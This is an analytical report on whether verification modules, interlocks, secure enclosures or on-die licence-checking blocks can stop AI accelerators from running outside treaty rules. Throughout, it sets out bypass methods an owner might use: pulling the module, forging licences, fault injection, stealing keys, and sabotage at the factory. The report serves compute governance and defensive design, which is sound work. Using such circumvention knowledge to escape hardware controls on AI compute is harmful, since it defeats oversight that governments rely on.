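# Preventing AI accelerators from operating without or around an attached verification module

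## What it means for an attached module to gate an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of machine learning, together with its memory and the board that carries it. Developers train the largest AI models on tens of thousands of accelerators at once, and few companies can make accelerators, so many proposals for regulating AI start with this hardware. Some would place a verification module next to each accelerator to check whether its use complies with agreed rules. In the strictest versions, the accelerator works only while the module authorizes it.

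Suppose a state has accepted such an arrangement by treaty, keeping its accelerators in its own data centres and agreeing to run them only under a module that both sides can inspect. Its engineers have physical access to the hardware and a well-equipped workshop. If the government changes its mind and orders them to get rid of the module, can the module still hold the state to the agreement?

A separate device can be easier for a rival state to trust than the accelerator itself. A leading accelerator has hundreds of billions of transistors and its design is a trade secret, so a rival state has little hope of auditing it. A small processor beside it can have a published design. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea with a proposal called flexHEG, which combines an auditable "guarantee processor" that checks the rules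 with a secure enclosure around both the processor and the accelerator.

### The parts of a 72-accelerator rack

NVIDIA lists its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators, as in full production. According to NVIDIA's technical description, each accelerator has two compute dies (bare pieces of silicon) with a total of 336 billion transistors. Up to 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the dies and exchange data with them at up to 22 terabytes a second. Two accelerators share a board with one CPU, the general-purpose processor that sends them data and instructions. Each compute tray holds two of these boards, and the rack holds eighteen trays.

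Power comes in along a metal rail called the bus bar. *Meta's Catalina Platform (NVL72)* (Arnold and Bowman, 2025) describes Meta's version of the previous generation, in which a power distribution board in each tray converts 48 volts to 12. Voltage regulators close to the chip then lower this to the roughly one volt a die needs. Equipment outside the accelerator can already cut the supply. Meta's racks have a controller that monitors for coolant leaks and, depending on the leak's severity, puts machines on standby or switches their power off.

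An accelerator with power still needs firmware, the low-level code that sets up a chip before any other program runs. NVIDIA's (2025) release notes for the GB300 version of the rack list separate firmware for the accelerator, the CPU's start-up code, the programmable logic chips, the network cards and the management controllers. A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer that stays on while the rest of the tray is in standby, and operators use it to switch machines on, read temperatures and load updates. *Case Study* (Norton, 2025), a talk on NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 racks, shows the BMC on narrow side links, separate from the wide links that carry the workload.

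Each accelerator connects to two networks. The scale-up network joins all 72 accelerators in a rack through switches, at 3.6 terabytes a second for each accelerator, counting both directions. The scale-out network joins racks to each other, and an accelerator reaches it through a network interface controller (NIC) at 1.6 terabits (0.2 terabytes) a second. A module in the NIC therefore has a far slower stream to process, but it cannot directly observe traffic that stays inside the rack, where the 72 accelerators have substantial computing power on their own.

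Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the technical companion to the flexHEG overview, discuss most of the places where a module, or its functions, could go:

| Place | Form of attachment | What it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Die | A block in the silicon, or new firmware on control processors already there | The chip's internal state |
| HBM | Logic inside future memory stacks | Model weights and intermediate results |
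| Board and voltage regulators | A sensor or switch on the supply | Power draw, perhaps on and off |
| Boot firmware | A device that checks, supplies or unlocks the start-up code | Whether the chip starts, and with which code |
| Management controller | A replacement for the card that carries the BMC | Power readings, resets, updates |
| Free expansion slot in the tray | A plug-in card | Accelerator memory, where the system allows such reads |
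| Scale-up links | A device at the rack's switches | Traffic among the 72 accelerators |
| NIC | A replacement network card | Traffic between racks, and accelerator memory |
| Scale-out network | A device at the data centre's switches | Traffic between racks |

Some of these parts are easy to exchange, as large operators have shown for their own reasons. Arnold and Bowman compare ten of Meta's boards with NVIDIA's reference design, and Meta took over none of them unchanged. It redesigned the power distribution board, left out NVIDIA's BMC board and put the BMC on a plug-in card of its own. Amazon, according to Petrie and Aarne, fits its own NICs. This is good news for a regulator who wants to add a module without redesigning the chip, and equally good news for an owner who wants to take the module out again. (Meta worked with NVIDIA on its changes, help that a treaty-breaker might have to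 do without.)

### Gating, monitoring and attestation

A module gates an accelerator if the accelerator can do useful work only while the module continues to authorize it. Monitoring is weaker because a module that logs power draw or network traffic gives an inspector records to read later but does not stop the accelerator, whatever the log contains. Attestation, a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it runs, is also weaker. Petrie and Aarne note that attestation makes records of a workload hard to falsify but leaves the developer free to run other software and present no record of it.

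*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts twenty proposed mechanisms by function into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Gating is a form of enforcement, and Ansari considers enforcement mechanisms built into hardware to be among the least mature of the twenty.

A module can gate an accelerator only if withholding its approval has a physical effect on the accelerator. Either the module controls something the accelerator needs, such as power, data or start-up code, or the accelerator has a built-in function that stops it from working without proof from the module. This report uses the term "chip-side cooperation" for the built-in function. Without either mechanism, the module can only monitor the accelerator, even if its cryptography is strong.

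Petrie and Aarne describe licences, signed approvals that let an accelerator work for a limited time or amount of computation, after which the guarantee processor blocks it. With a three-month licence, an owner who breaks with the treaty on the first day can still use the accelerator for three months. Shorter licences reduce that time but put a heavier burden on operators, because the accelerators stop if a new licence arrives late. If licences limit computation instead of time, the owner can secretly leave accelerators idle and save up the allowance.

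### How one device proves its approval to another

A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a private key, which the signer keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and nobody without the private key can feasibly produce one. A signature alone does not show when the signer made it, so protocols add a nonce, a number used once.

An accelerator might be designed to request approval every hour. It generates a random number, or nonce, such as 4821 (a real nonce would be far longer) and sends it to the module. The module checks its rules and signs a message that contains 4821 and grants this accelerator one hour. The accelerator checks the signature against the public key, confirms that the message contains 4821, and continues running. An hour later it generates a new number, 9067. If engineers replay a recording of the first message, the accelerator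 stops because the message contains 4821 instead of 9067.

The exchange works only if the accelerator does the checking, using code and a public key that the owner cannot change. An owner who can replace that key can sign his own approvals. Designers therefore anchor the check in a root of trust, the component whose keys and code the rest of the system relies on without further checking. Secure boot then extends the protection to the firmware. At each start, the device verifies the firmware's signature and runs only code that passes. Physical access weakens this protection. Petrie and Aarne describe attackers who disturb the supply voltage during the signature check, so that a device without countermeasures accepts firmware it should reject. A correct answer also does not prove that the module is nearby, because a genuine module in another building could have given it.

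Much of this technology is already in current racks. NVIDIA's attestation glossary has entries for both an internal and an external root of trust, so a security component outside the main processor is not unusual. On the Vera Rubin rack, NVIDIA offers attestation for CPUs, accelerators, NICs, firmware, drivers and the running workload. Customers compare the results with reference values that NVIDIA supplies. But NVIDIA built this for customers who do not want to trust their cloud provider. A treaty partner would have to rely on NVIDIA's keys and reference values, and would also have to deal with an owner who can open the machine.

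### Covert and overt adversaries

How strong the module has to be depends on whether the treaty uses it for verification or enforcement. Verification means checking whether past computing followed the rules, while enforcement means preventing the owner from breaking them in the future. Petrie and Aarne associate each task with a different opponent.

A covert adversary cheats only if it can avoid detection. Petrie and Aarne put companies under domestic regulation in this class. They expect a company to limit the secret to a few trusted people, because employees may talk, and to tamper with so few devices that it could report them as lost if an inspector asked for them. They compare this to the Volkswagen emissions fraud, which involved dozens of employees. A state under treaty verification also counts as a covert adversary, because if it broke the treaty openly there would be nothing left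 to verify. But a state could assign hundreds of specialists to the effort, and it may have helped design or manufacture the module, which would have given it a chance to leave a subtle weakness in it.

An overt adversary does not care whether its tampering is discovered. Petrie and Aarne imagine a state that renounces its commitments and sets thousands of experts to work on the devices. A tamper-evident enclosure, which shows afterwards that somebody opened it, can deter a covert adversary if inspectors check it, but it does not deter an overt one. Enforcement against an overt adversary therefore requires a tamper-responsive enclosure, which acts as soon as it detects tampering, for example by permanently disabling the accelerator before the experts reach the module.

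The difficulty of circumvention depends on the number of devices as much as on the skill required. An attacker may need to break into only one device to steal a model, but an owner escaping a licensing scheme has to bypass the module on thousands or perhaps millions. If a physical bypass took one technician a full day per accelerator (an invented figure), a fleet of 100,000 would keep 500 technicians busy for 200 working days, and some boards would be ruined. A flaw in the module's firmware could make this much easier, because once someone has found it, the owner may be able to use the same file to bypass the module on every machine. Petrie and Aarne therefore ask only that the drawbacks of circumvention outweigh the gains for most actors in most circumstances, not that the module be perfect. For a covert adversary those drawbacks include getting caught, while for an overt one they are mainly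 expense, ruined hardware and delay.

### Four kinds of bypass

Bypass means running the accelerator with the module removed, replaced, deceived or routed around. Removal is the crudest method, and it works whenever the accelerator doesn't need the module to run. For example, if the module is a card that only reads memory through an expansion slot, engineers can pull it out and the machine keeps working. Replacement means swapping the module for one that always approves. If the accelerator checks signatures, the substitute needs a valid key, which is why Petrie and Aarne include theft of authorization keys among the attacks to expect.

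A deceived module is genuine and still in place but gives approval on false grounds. The owner might feed it invented readings, reset its count of computations, exploit a bug in its firmware or disguise a forbidden workload as a permitted one. Petrie and Aarne warn that even direct reads of accelerator memory can be false, since the data may pass through several components that a skilled owner controls. Routing around the module means that power, code or data reaches the accelerator by another path, so the module's reports are accurate but irrelevant. One of Petrie and Aarne's examples is a hidden bridge between two clusters that the owner has declared separate.

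Designers disagree about which defence can close all four routes. Petrie and Aarne favour an interlock, a component through which all data and instructions must pass, with a secure enclosure around it and the accelerator. A rival view is that no component outside the chip can constrain an owner with a workshop, so the chip itself must do the checking. Ansari would accept less than prevention and argues for tamper-evident assurance, which would make bypass visible and leave the response to governments, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections. Another objection applies to any off-switch, however secure. A device that can stop a country's accelerators is a target for sabotage, a danger that Petrie and Aarne acknowledge.

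## The case that a module in the data path and a shared enclosure can gate the accelerator

An accelerator is useless to its owner if no data can get in or out. If it sits in a sealed enclosure and the module occupies the only opening, its instructions, input data and results must all pass through the module. When the module closes the opening, the accelerator may still have power and even keep running, but it soon runs out of work and cannot deliver what it has finished. The module can therefore gate the accelerator without the accelerator itself checking for approval.

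In the flexHEG proposal, a secure enclosure surrounds the accelerator and the verification module, and data enters and leaves through an interlock. Petrie and Aarne argue that a regulator can then treat the accelerator as a black box, so its designer has to share less information, nobody has to audit the chip, and engineers can adapt the module to an unfamiliar accelerator more quickly. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), required that an owner have no technically viable way to bypass the check without permanently disabling the device, even through highly sophisticated tampering.

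The interlock could also enforce a treaty's cap on the computation that goes into one AI model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each interlock keeps a log with a separate entry for every accelerator that contributed to the data it holds, and attaches this log to whatever it sends. If accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and passes its result to B, which performs 1,000 more and passes the result back, A's log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, 3,000 in total. With a single running total, A would add B's reported 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own operations twice. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report on the project, proposes that the module block any step that combines intermediate results whose total exceeds the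 cap.

The least reliable part of this is each accelerator's own count, because the interlock can't see inside the chip. The interim report acknowledges that figures from a secret or very complicated chip may be untrustworthy, and relies instead on the traffic through the module and the module's own clock. Multiplying elapsed time by the chip's top speed still gives an upper limit on the work done. Petrie and Aarne also want the guarantee processor to recompute a sample of the work. They suggest giving it about 1/192 of the computing power of an NVIDIA Blackwell accelerator, enough to check one of the chip's 192 processing units.

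This design requires trust in the guarantee processor instead of the accelerator. To check it, Petrie and Aarne would compare its published design with scans of randomly selected chips. They could also buy three processors from different manufacturers, run the same instructions on all of them and use the majority result, though this might make it easier for a single compromised processor to sabotage the accelerator. New rules would take effect only with signatures from an agreed number of parties, so that no state could loosen or tighten them alone.

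### Four places for the interlock

Petrie and Aarne name four places for an interlock: on the accelerator's die, on a chiplet (a small separate piece of silicon next to the die), in the high-bandwidth memory, and in a separate relay or switch.

Putting the module on the accelerator's own die offers the best protection. An attacker would probably need a focused ion beam machine, which cuts and rewires circuits at microscopic scale, to alter the logic there. Diverting accelerators from the factory before they receive their module is also hard, because the same manufacturing mask produces both. But the accelerator's designer has to build the interlock in, and outsiders then have to audit a block inside a proprietary chip. Putting the module on a chiplet requires much the same help from the designer. The black-box argument therefore loses most of its appeal in these two positions, because it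 was attractive for not needing the designer's involvement.

Every leading accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory and few companies can make it, so if the interlock were built into the memory, an owner would struggle to produce a substitute without it. However, current memory stacks have little or no programmable computing ability, and Petrie and Aarne cite only efforts by manufacturers such as Samsung to add some.

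A separate relay is the only one of the four that engineers could fit to a finished accelerator. It also has the easiest job, because traffic thins out with distance from the die. For NVIDIA's H100, an accelerator from 2022, Petrie and Aarne give these approximate rates:

| Position of the interlock | Data it must carry |
|---|---|
| Between die and memory | 3 terabytes a second |
| On NVLink, NVIDIA's scale-up links | 900 gigabytes a second |
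| On PCIe, the standard connection towards the wider network | 128 gigabytes a second |

An interlock on PCIe thus handles about a seventh as much traffic as one on NVLink would, and less than a twentieth as much as one on the memory interface. The rates at those faster positions also rise between generations. The Vera Rubin rack has about seven times the H100's memory rate and four times its NVLink rate, so an interlock that kept up with one generation could throttle the next. Petrie and Aarne concede this drawback, which a passive sensor doesn't share.

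Rules that delay traffic would add to the interlock's load, because it would have to store the traffic in the meantime. Petrie and Aarne suggest that delaying outside data by a few seconds might be enough to hamper an owner who secretly combines separate workloads. Three seconds of traffic is up to 384 gigabytes on PCIe or 2.7 terabytes on NVLink.

Petrie and Aarne favour the NIC for retrofitting. It is easy to replace and usually simpler than a CPU, so it has fewer places to attack. Recent models contain programmable processors and encryption hardware that handles up to 800 gigabits a second. Amazon already uses its Nitro network cards as a security boundary between customers' virtual machines. A management controller would be easier to replace, but it sits off the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings. The large cloud companies would still have to give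 up their own network hardware and protocols, which Petrie and Aarne consider possible but costly.

A more basic problem is that the NIC isn't the only way in and out of an accelerator. Scale-up traffic and the CPU's instructions bypass it, and Petrie and Aarne describe a Blackwell rack as also having a separate "frontend" network for the internet and storage, and a third network for management. A NIC can serve as a full interlock only if the enclosure also surrounds the CPUs and every accelerator on the same scale-up links (72 accelerators in current racks), and if a module guards the other two networks as well.

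### What the enclosure adds

Without an enclosure, the owner's engineers could bypass the module by connecting a cable on the accelerator's side of the interlock. The enclosure has to either make that connection impossible to hide or make the accelerator unusable before anyone can complete the connection.

Most designs start with a conductor embedded in the enclosure's walls. The module measures either the electrical resistance of a mesh or the capacitance (ability to hold charge) of a winding track, and a drill that cuts or displaces the conductor changes the reading. Another method sends radio waves through the interior and compares the response with a stored pattern, since a foreign object alters the reflections. Petrie and Aarne caution that the radio prototype they cite was tested only with metallic probes. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, voltage disturbances and sudden temperature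 changes. A battery keeps the system running if the owner cuts the power, and in the interim report's design, losing the battery also counts as tampering.

Enclosure PUFs don't need a battery. A PUF, or physically unclonable function, derives a secret key from tiny manufacturing differences in an object, in this case differences in the electrical properties of the mesh in the enclosure wall. The device measures the mesh whenever it needs the key and stores no copy. Opening the wall changes the measurements, so the device can no longer derive the key it needs to sign attestations or decrypt protected data.

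Petrie and Aarne list several weaknesses. Deriving the key might take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds. Each time the device uses the key, it also passes through wires and registers where a skilled enough attacker might read it. The biggest difficulty for gating is that losing the key stops an accelerator only if the accelerator needs something the key unlocks, such as its firmware or tuning data. That data may be the same across a whole fleet, in which case an owner who obtains one copy, perhaps from a single disloyal employee of the manufacturer, can use it on every machine.

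Tamper response goes further and destroys the accelerator. Charged capacitors can send an excessive voltage through critical circuits. Antifuses can also destroy the chip from within if designers scatter thousands or millions of them through the die and make its circuits depend on them. These tiny elements start out disconnected and connect permanently under high voltage. The interim report leaves open whether an automated ion beam could repair them quickly. A more experimental option is nanothermite, which burns very hot after a small electrical pulse. For early systems, the 2025 overview by Petrie and colleagues suggests a stopgap that erases the memory and, optionally, the start-up code.

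These parts differ in how late engineers can add them:

| Part | Effect of opening the enclosure | Addition to a finished accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Seals and cameras | Leaves a trace for inspectors | Yes |
| Mesh or radio sensing | Triggers an alarm or response | Probably, if the enclosure leaves room for cooling |
| Enclosure PUF | Destroys a key | Only useful if the accelerator depends on data under that key |
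| Capacitors | Burn out critical circuits | Yes |
| Antifuses | Disable circuits throughout the die | No |
| Nanothermite | Destroys the chip by heat | Best added when the manufacturer packages the chip |

So a retrofit can include a self-destruct mechanism. But the $10 million to $100 million development programme that Petrie and Aarne propose combines a NIC interlock with an enclosure that is only tamper-evident. They leave protection against an overt adversary to a possible separate project.

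### Heat and repairs

Secure enclosures have protected small cryptographic processors for decades. An accelerator is harder to enclose because a single B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, all of which has to leave through the barrier.

One solution is to make the barrier conduct the heat. The interim report calculates the effect of placing two centimetres of copper over a chip that gives off 700 watts from a die of 820 square millimetres. The temperature difference across the copper is the heat flow per unit of area, times the thickness, divided by the conductivity. This comes to about 42 °C, so a die with 20 °C on the far side of the copper would run at 62 °C. That is acceptable, but a wall with meshes and sensors in it is unlikely to conduct as well as solid copper. Other designs use a coolant. Air could pass through a metallized foam that leaves no straight path for a tool, with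 radio sensing to detect changes in the foam. A liquid could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and transfer its heat to a second loop at the wall.

Repairs are the more awkward problem, since an enclosure is most secure if nobody opens it. Petrie and Aarne note that Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, and traced 78 percent of the unexpected ones to hardware. At that rate, a sealed group of 72 accelerators would have about two interruptions in the same period. Many of these might need only a restart, but over several years some would need a technician. Operators could install spare accelerators and leave the failed ones in place. Petrie and Aarne think this suits a rack in which all accelerators connect through central switches better than it suits Google's grid layout, where a dead device disturbs the routes between its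 neighbours.

With one accelerator per enclosure, technicians could replace faulty units much as they do today, and an attacker who opened an enclosure would gain only one chip. But the scale-up links would then cross the enclosure wall, and the interlock would have to carry their traffic at 900 gigabytes a second on an H100, or four times that on a Vera Rubin. An enclosure around the whole rack would keep those links inside, so the slower NIC could serve as the interlock, but repairs would be difficult and a single successful break-in would yield 72 accelerators. The flexHEG papers discuss both sizes without settling on one.

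### How much of this exists

Ansari objects that the published literature does not address how much performance a chip loses when all its traffic passes through a guarantee processor. This matters because operators will accept only a limited slowdown. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that operators would accept 1 or 2 percent extra cost in typical cases, 5 percent if regulation demanded it, and 20 percent with high-level backing. The performance objection is fairly weak at the NIC, since commercial cards already encrypt traffic as it passes. It is stronger at the scale-up links, where data rates exceed what such encryption hardware usually has to handle. The design also creates a single point of failure, although Ansari grants that one enclosed processor is easier to harden than many small checks spread across a die.

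Some evidence for the interlock principle comes from research with a different purpose. *TeeM3* (Asmussen, Haas and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, developed largely at the Barkhausen Institut in Dresden, that enforces security outside the processors. It divides a chip into tiles, each with a processor core, an accelerator or memory, and places a small "trusted communication unit" between each tile and the network that connects the tiles. A tile can reach another only through channels set up in these units. Once the system locks a unit, even the operating system's kernel cannot change its channels. An accelerator needs no security features or operating-system software of its own to work in this system.

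Asmussen and colleagues built this with two accelerators on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. They report that it adds little performance overhead and reduces the hardware users have to trust by a factor of 1.8. The result supports the claim that a gatekeeper outside an accelerator can confine it without its cooperation. But the design targets single-board computers in robots, cars and medical devices, which handle far less traffic than an AI data centre. The communication units also share a chip with the tiles they guard, and the threat model excludes physical attacks unless designers add memory encryption. *TeeM3* therefore has little bearing on an owner who has the tools to tamper with the hardware, which is the threat the enclosure has to address.

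Work on flexHEG itself has produced less. The 2024 memo said that compelling prototypes were possible by the end of 2025 with a consolidated effort. The interim report mentions a proof of concept being built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, though it was not meant to meet all the security requirements. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne referred to a prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements, which is monitoring rather than gating. A year later Ansari still classed the flexHEG design as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype.

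The enclosure remains the most doubtful part. Petrie and Aarne count four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware, and know of no public break of any of them, although researchers defeated an older IBM model. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether a state could compromise the best enclosures. Eight months later, Petrie and Aarne wrote that states probably can, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. Whether the enclosure holds against an overt adversary depends on that cost. A state with 100,000 accelerators could ruin 1,000 while learning to defeat the enclosure and still use the other 99 percent, if the method then worked quickly and reliably on them.

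Retrofitting makes the attacker's work easier. Petrie and Aarne concede that an added module is easier to decouple from the accelerator than one the manufacturer builds in, and they rely on the enclosure to compensate. The interim report adds that someone who intercepts accelerators before they receive their modules gets unrestricted chips. The one exception it notes is an accelerator cryptographically paired with its module so that it cannot run without the module, but this requires support on the chip itself, which the black-box argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

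The 2025 overview is also less ambitious than the original idea, which came from David Dalrymple, one of its co-authors. He had imagined devices so free of bugs and so resistant to tampering that no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. The overview judges this probably infeasible for early versions, partly because nobody could justify trusting a technology so completely before it was widely used. It expects occasional physical inspections to be necessary in practice, which would require a register of every device's owner and location.

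## The case that the chip itself must do the checking

An ordinary accelerator works for anyone who can supply it with power, data and start-up code. An enclosure or interlock only keeps the owner away from the chip, and an owner who gets past it can use the chip without restriction. If the manufacturer instead builds the check into the die, the accelerator does nothing useful without a valid approval, even if the owner strips away the enclosure, the module and the network card. The party that issues the approvals can then be in another country.

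*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, contains an early version of this case. It proposes a hardened "security module" on every high-performance AI chip for data centres. The module would be part of the chip's hardware. It would stop the chip from operating unless the chip had current firmware and software and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence from the manufacturer or a regulator.

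Companies already sell something similar. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) cites Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip. The paper divides a licensing system into the licence, a meter that counts the work, and a throttling action for when the licence runs out. Ansari describes a partial throttling scheme from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed accelerator falls back to 1 percent of its performance, so 100,000 unlicensed accelerators would still do the work of 1,000 at full performance.

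Commercial licensing doesn't have to withstand a state that can physically tamper with the chip, though. CNAS acknowledged that manufacturers don't typically design these features to resist well-resourced attackers with physical access, and estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to make them secure enough.

### An off-switch in thousands of pieces

A single security module gives an attacker one target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across the die, each controlling circuitry the chip needs to function.

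When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero. Each block generates a random 128-bit nonce, and a controller on the chip collects the nonces and sends them, probably through the owner, to an authorizer such as a regulator. The authorizer signs a licence for each nonce with its private key. When a licence comes back, the block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring and, if the licence is valid, raises the allowance by a set amount. Each operation uses one unit of the allowance. Whenever the allowance is zero, the block stops the circuitry it controls until another licence arrives.

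That circuitry could be very simple. One of Petrie's examples is a switch that reads the first bit of a data packet's address and sends the packet left for a 0 and right for a 1. If a few such switches stop, data goes missing and the results of the whole computation are wrong.

To stop a chip, the authorizer only has to stop signing licences, so the design doesn't depend on an "off" signal that might never reach a smuggled chip in a shielded room. Cutting the power doesn't help the owner, because the allowance returns to zero. The owner can carry the messages without being trusted, since he can delay or discard a licence but cannot forge one. Petrie suggests licences that last days, to allow time to repair a broken network connection.

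### Why many blocks favour the defender

In most computer security, the defender has to stop every attack, while the attacker needs only one to succeed. Petrie argues that embedded blocks reverse this. An attacker who disables one block out of 10,000 gains almost nothing, and still has to disable the others without damaging the circuits beside them.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an engineer with a focused ion beam machine could disable a security block in one minute and leave the chip unharmed 99.9 percent of the time. If each chip had one block, he could disable it on nearly every chip without damaging the chip. If each chip had 10,000 blocks, each would take him a week of uninterrupted work and have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving. The edits would also be delicate. Petrie notes that the smallest features of current AI chips are finer than most common ion beam tools can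 resolve, and he would place the security circuits right next to the logic they control. An attacker could instead disturb the supply voltage to upset the signature checks, but this is unreliable even against one circuit, and he would have to succeed against thousands that run their checks at random times.

This multiplication works only if the attacker has to defeat the blocks separately. Some weaknesses affect all of them at once, and Petrie proposes a countermeasure for each:

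| Common weakness | What the attacker gains | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the block's design | One method that works on every copy | Several independently designed kinds of block on each chip |
| Useful circuits that no block controls | A way to compute without approval | An audit of the chip's entire layout |
| A weak signature algorithm | Forged licences | Different algorithms, and some blocks without cryptography |
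| Sabotage during design or manufacture | A hidden way past the blocks | Taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips |
| Theft of the licensing key | Unlimited genuine licences | Keys that several parties must use together |

A block without cryptography could serve as a backup in case the mathematics behind the other blocks fails. It could hold 10,000 secret bits that the authorizer also knows, and require 50 of them each month. By Petrie's estimate, an eavesdropper would know at most half the bits after five years and would have to guess about 25 of the 50. Trying all 2<sup>25</sup> (34 million) possibilities would take about a year at one guess a second. The estimate assumes that the attacker has to answer an average challenge and can't wait for an easier one.

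Sabotage during manufacture may be the most serious entry in the table for a treaty. Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to edit thousands of chips one by one, but a backdoor inserted at the factory would affect an entire production run. Petrie designs chiefly against an opponent weaker than a treaty-breaking government, namely a secret, non-state project with about $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. He treats a state that attacks openly as a more ambitious case.

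### How much of the chip the blocks would take up

Most of a block is the circuit that checks signatures. Petrie cites a compact circuit for ECDSA, a widely used signature algorithm, with about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors a gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which he rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100. On a Vera Rubin accelerator, which has 336 billion transistors, the share would be 0.12 percent.

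Ansari thinks the budget of 40,000 looks tight, because smartcards and payment terminals need considerable extra circuitry to protect against voltage disturbances and attackers who infer secrets from power use. Power use hardly matters in the main design, because its blocks contain only a public key. Voltage disturbances do matter, but even blocks three times as large would together take up only 1.5 percent of an H100. Placing the blocks may be harder than finding room for them. Petrie concedes that thousands of blocks could complicate the chip's physical design, and would put them where signals arrive earlier than they need to.

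The random nonces also need a calculation, because a block that repeated an old nonce would accept the old licence again. Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, two licences per block per day, and five years of use. He gives the total as 36 trillion licences, but his factors multiply to about 3.65 trillion:

1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 365 × 5 = 3,650,000,000,000

The published total would be correct if each chip had 10,000 blocks, but the mistake makes no practical difference. There are about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible nonces, so the chance that a new one matches an old licence is about 1 in 10<sup>26</sup>, instead of the published 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>. Even if all those blocks drew a new nonce every second for five years, the chance of any match would be about 1 in 600 million. An attacker could more realistically make the generator predictable, so Petrie would combine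 several sources of randomness and include some blocks that count their licences in permanent memory instead.

### Stopping honest chips by mistake

An off-switch on the die can also stop an owner who has done nothing wrong. This risk matters more if approval depends on an uncertain measurement such as location. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments require new AI chips to function only if they securely attest to their location. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a rule can go wrong.

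Rajaraman and colleagues' design puts a 5G radio and a cut-off circuit in the accelerator's package and estimates distance from the time a signed reply takes to arrive. An earlier design by other researchers permanently erased the chip's key after a failed check. Rajaraman and colleagues compared that rule with short "execution leases" using simulated replies, and set the time limit so that one honest reply in a thousand would arrive too late. Permanent erasure disabled 11 of 20 honest chips within 1,000 checks, in line with the 63 percent chance that a chip fails at least once at that error rate. With leases, no honest chip stopped for longer than one round. Petrie's allowance has the same advantage, because a chip that uses up its allowance starts again with its next licence. The experiment did not test physical attacks, since the researchers assumed a tamper-resistant package.

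### The price of changing the chip

The biggest drawback is time. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that it would take 1 to 4 years to add such changes to all leading accelerator designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier AI development. If manufacturers had started in October 2026, the changeover would be complete between mid-2030 and autumn 2034, or later if the growth in computing power slowed. Nobody has a chip to start from, either. Ansari rates embedded off-switches as technically plausible but without a working prototype. (Licensing through firmware would be quicker, but Petrie considers it vulnerable to physical attacks on single points of failure.)

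Embedded blocks also do nothing about accelerators already sold, and every year of delay adds to that stock. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international AI agreements and find kill switches in four of them. They also cite the research institute Epoch AI's estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) adds that a developer could secretly combine registered new chips with unregistered old ones to push a training run above a legal limit.

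This design also requires more trust in the chip's maker. A rival state could no longer treat the accelerator as a black box, because it would need the manufacturer's full layout to establish that no useful path through the accelerator avoids the blocks. The chip's owner might be suspicious too. A thousand nonces per accelerator come to 16 kilobytes, so 100,000 accelerators would send out 1.6 gigabytes at every renewal. Random numbers look just like encrypted data, so an operator who keeps his data centre off the internet might worry that other data is leaving with them.

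Finally, the scheme depends on the licensing key. A thief who obtains it can license every chip that accepts it, and if the authorizer loses every copy, those chips stop permanently. Extra backups make loss less likely but theft easier. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to sign each licence. If any three of five parties could issue a licence together, a thief would need three keys, and the system would survive the loss of two. He also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage from a theft. But a hardwired key is part of the mask that prints the circuit, so each new key requires a changed mask, and chips already made can't switch to it.

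### Letting the attached module issue the licences

A security block can distinguish a genuine licence from a forged one, but it has no information about what the accelerator is computing. Something else has to decide whether the accelerator should get its next licence, and an attached module could do that. Petrie worked on both approaches, publishing the off-switch design five months after the flexHEG report he wrote with Aarne. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats licensing as a candidate for integration with flexHEG, but worth pursuing separately in the meantime.

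In a combined design, the module would hold the licensing key. The accelerator's blocks would send their nonces to the module, which would sign new licences only while its readings showed permitted use. Because the messages would travel only a few centimetres, licences could last minutes instead of days. If the owner removed the module, the licences would run out and the accelerator would stop. A substitute without the key could not restart it. Regulators could still change the rules by updating the module, without changing the circuits on the die.

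This would simplify what the enclosure has to do. It would mainly have to protect a key inside a small, cool processor, as existing enclosures already do. It would no longer have to keep an owner away from a 1,200-watt accelerator, because the bare accelerator would be useless to him.

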